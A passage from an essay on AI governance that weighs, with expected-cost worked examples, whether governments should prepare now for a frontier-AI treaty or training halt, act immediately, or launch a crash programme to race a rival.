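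A treaty or a halt is harder to judge, because it takes a long time to arrange, which is a reason to start early, but it is also expensive, which is a reason to wait. A government can partly get around this conflict by preparing now and deciding later. It could develop ways to check how other countries use their chips, negotiate draft terms and give an agency the legal power to stop a training run.

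Suppose that in the worked example, preparation costs 0.3 of the original 2 and reduces the chance of being too late from 60% to 10%. With *p* at 0.2, waiting without preparing has an expected cost of 2.56, while acting fully now costs 2. Preparing and then deciding costs

0.3 + 0.2(0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1.7) ≈ 1.0.

That is half the cost of acting fully now. Winter and Bullock propose much the same strategy for regulation in general, though they oppose a treaty banning frontier AI and think such a treaty has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Bullock concedes that a libertarian could doubt that the government would use its new tools only when needed. A government with an expensive new agency may indeed look for reasons to use it, but legislators could limit this risk by making the strongest powers expire unless they vote to renew them.

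Acting now is better than preparing if the danger is very likely and very close. With *p* at 0.8 and a 50% chance that a prepared government would act in time, preparing and then deciding has an expected cost of about 9, compared with 2 for acting now. Much of the disagreement between people who want an immediate pause and people who want to prepare for one is over these probabilities. The figure of 2 also assumes that acting now prevents the loss, but if one country pauses alone, its rivals may continue.

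#### A crash programme

A crash programme to win the race is probably the hardest action to reverse, because cancelling it might not stop a rival that had started racing in response. A government could still begin with the parts that would be useful anyway, such as new power stations.

The most valuable information for deciding whether to wait is what the rival is doing, and collecting it costs much less than a crash programme. The Alsos mission didn't find the evidence about Germany's bomb until the American bomb was nearly ready. If American intelligence could show within a year or two whether Beijing was seriously trying to build AGI, the option value of waiting would be large, as long as the American lead lasted that long. If collecting the evidence would take longer than a rival needed to catch up, waiting for it would be much harder to defend.
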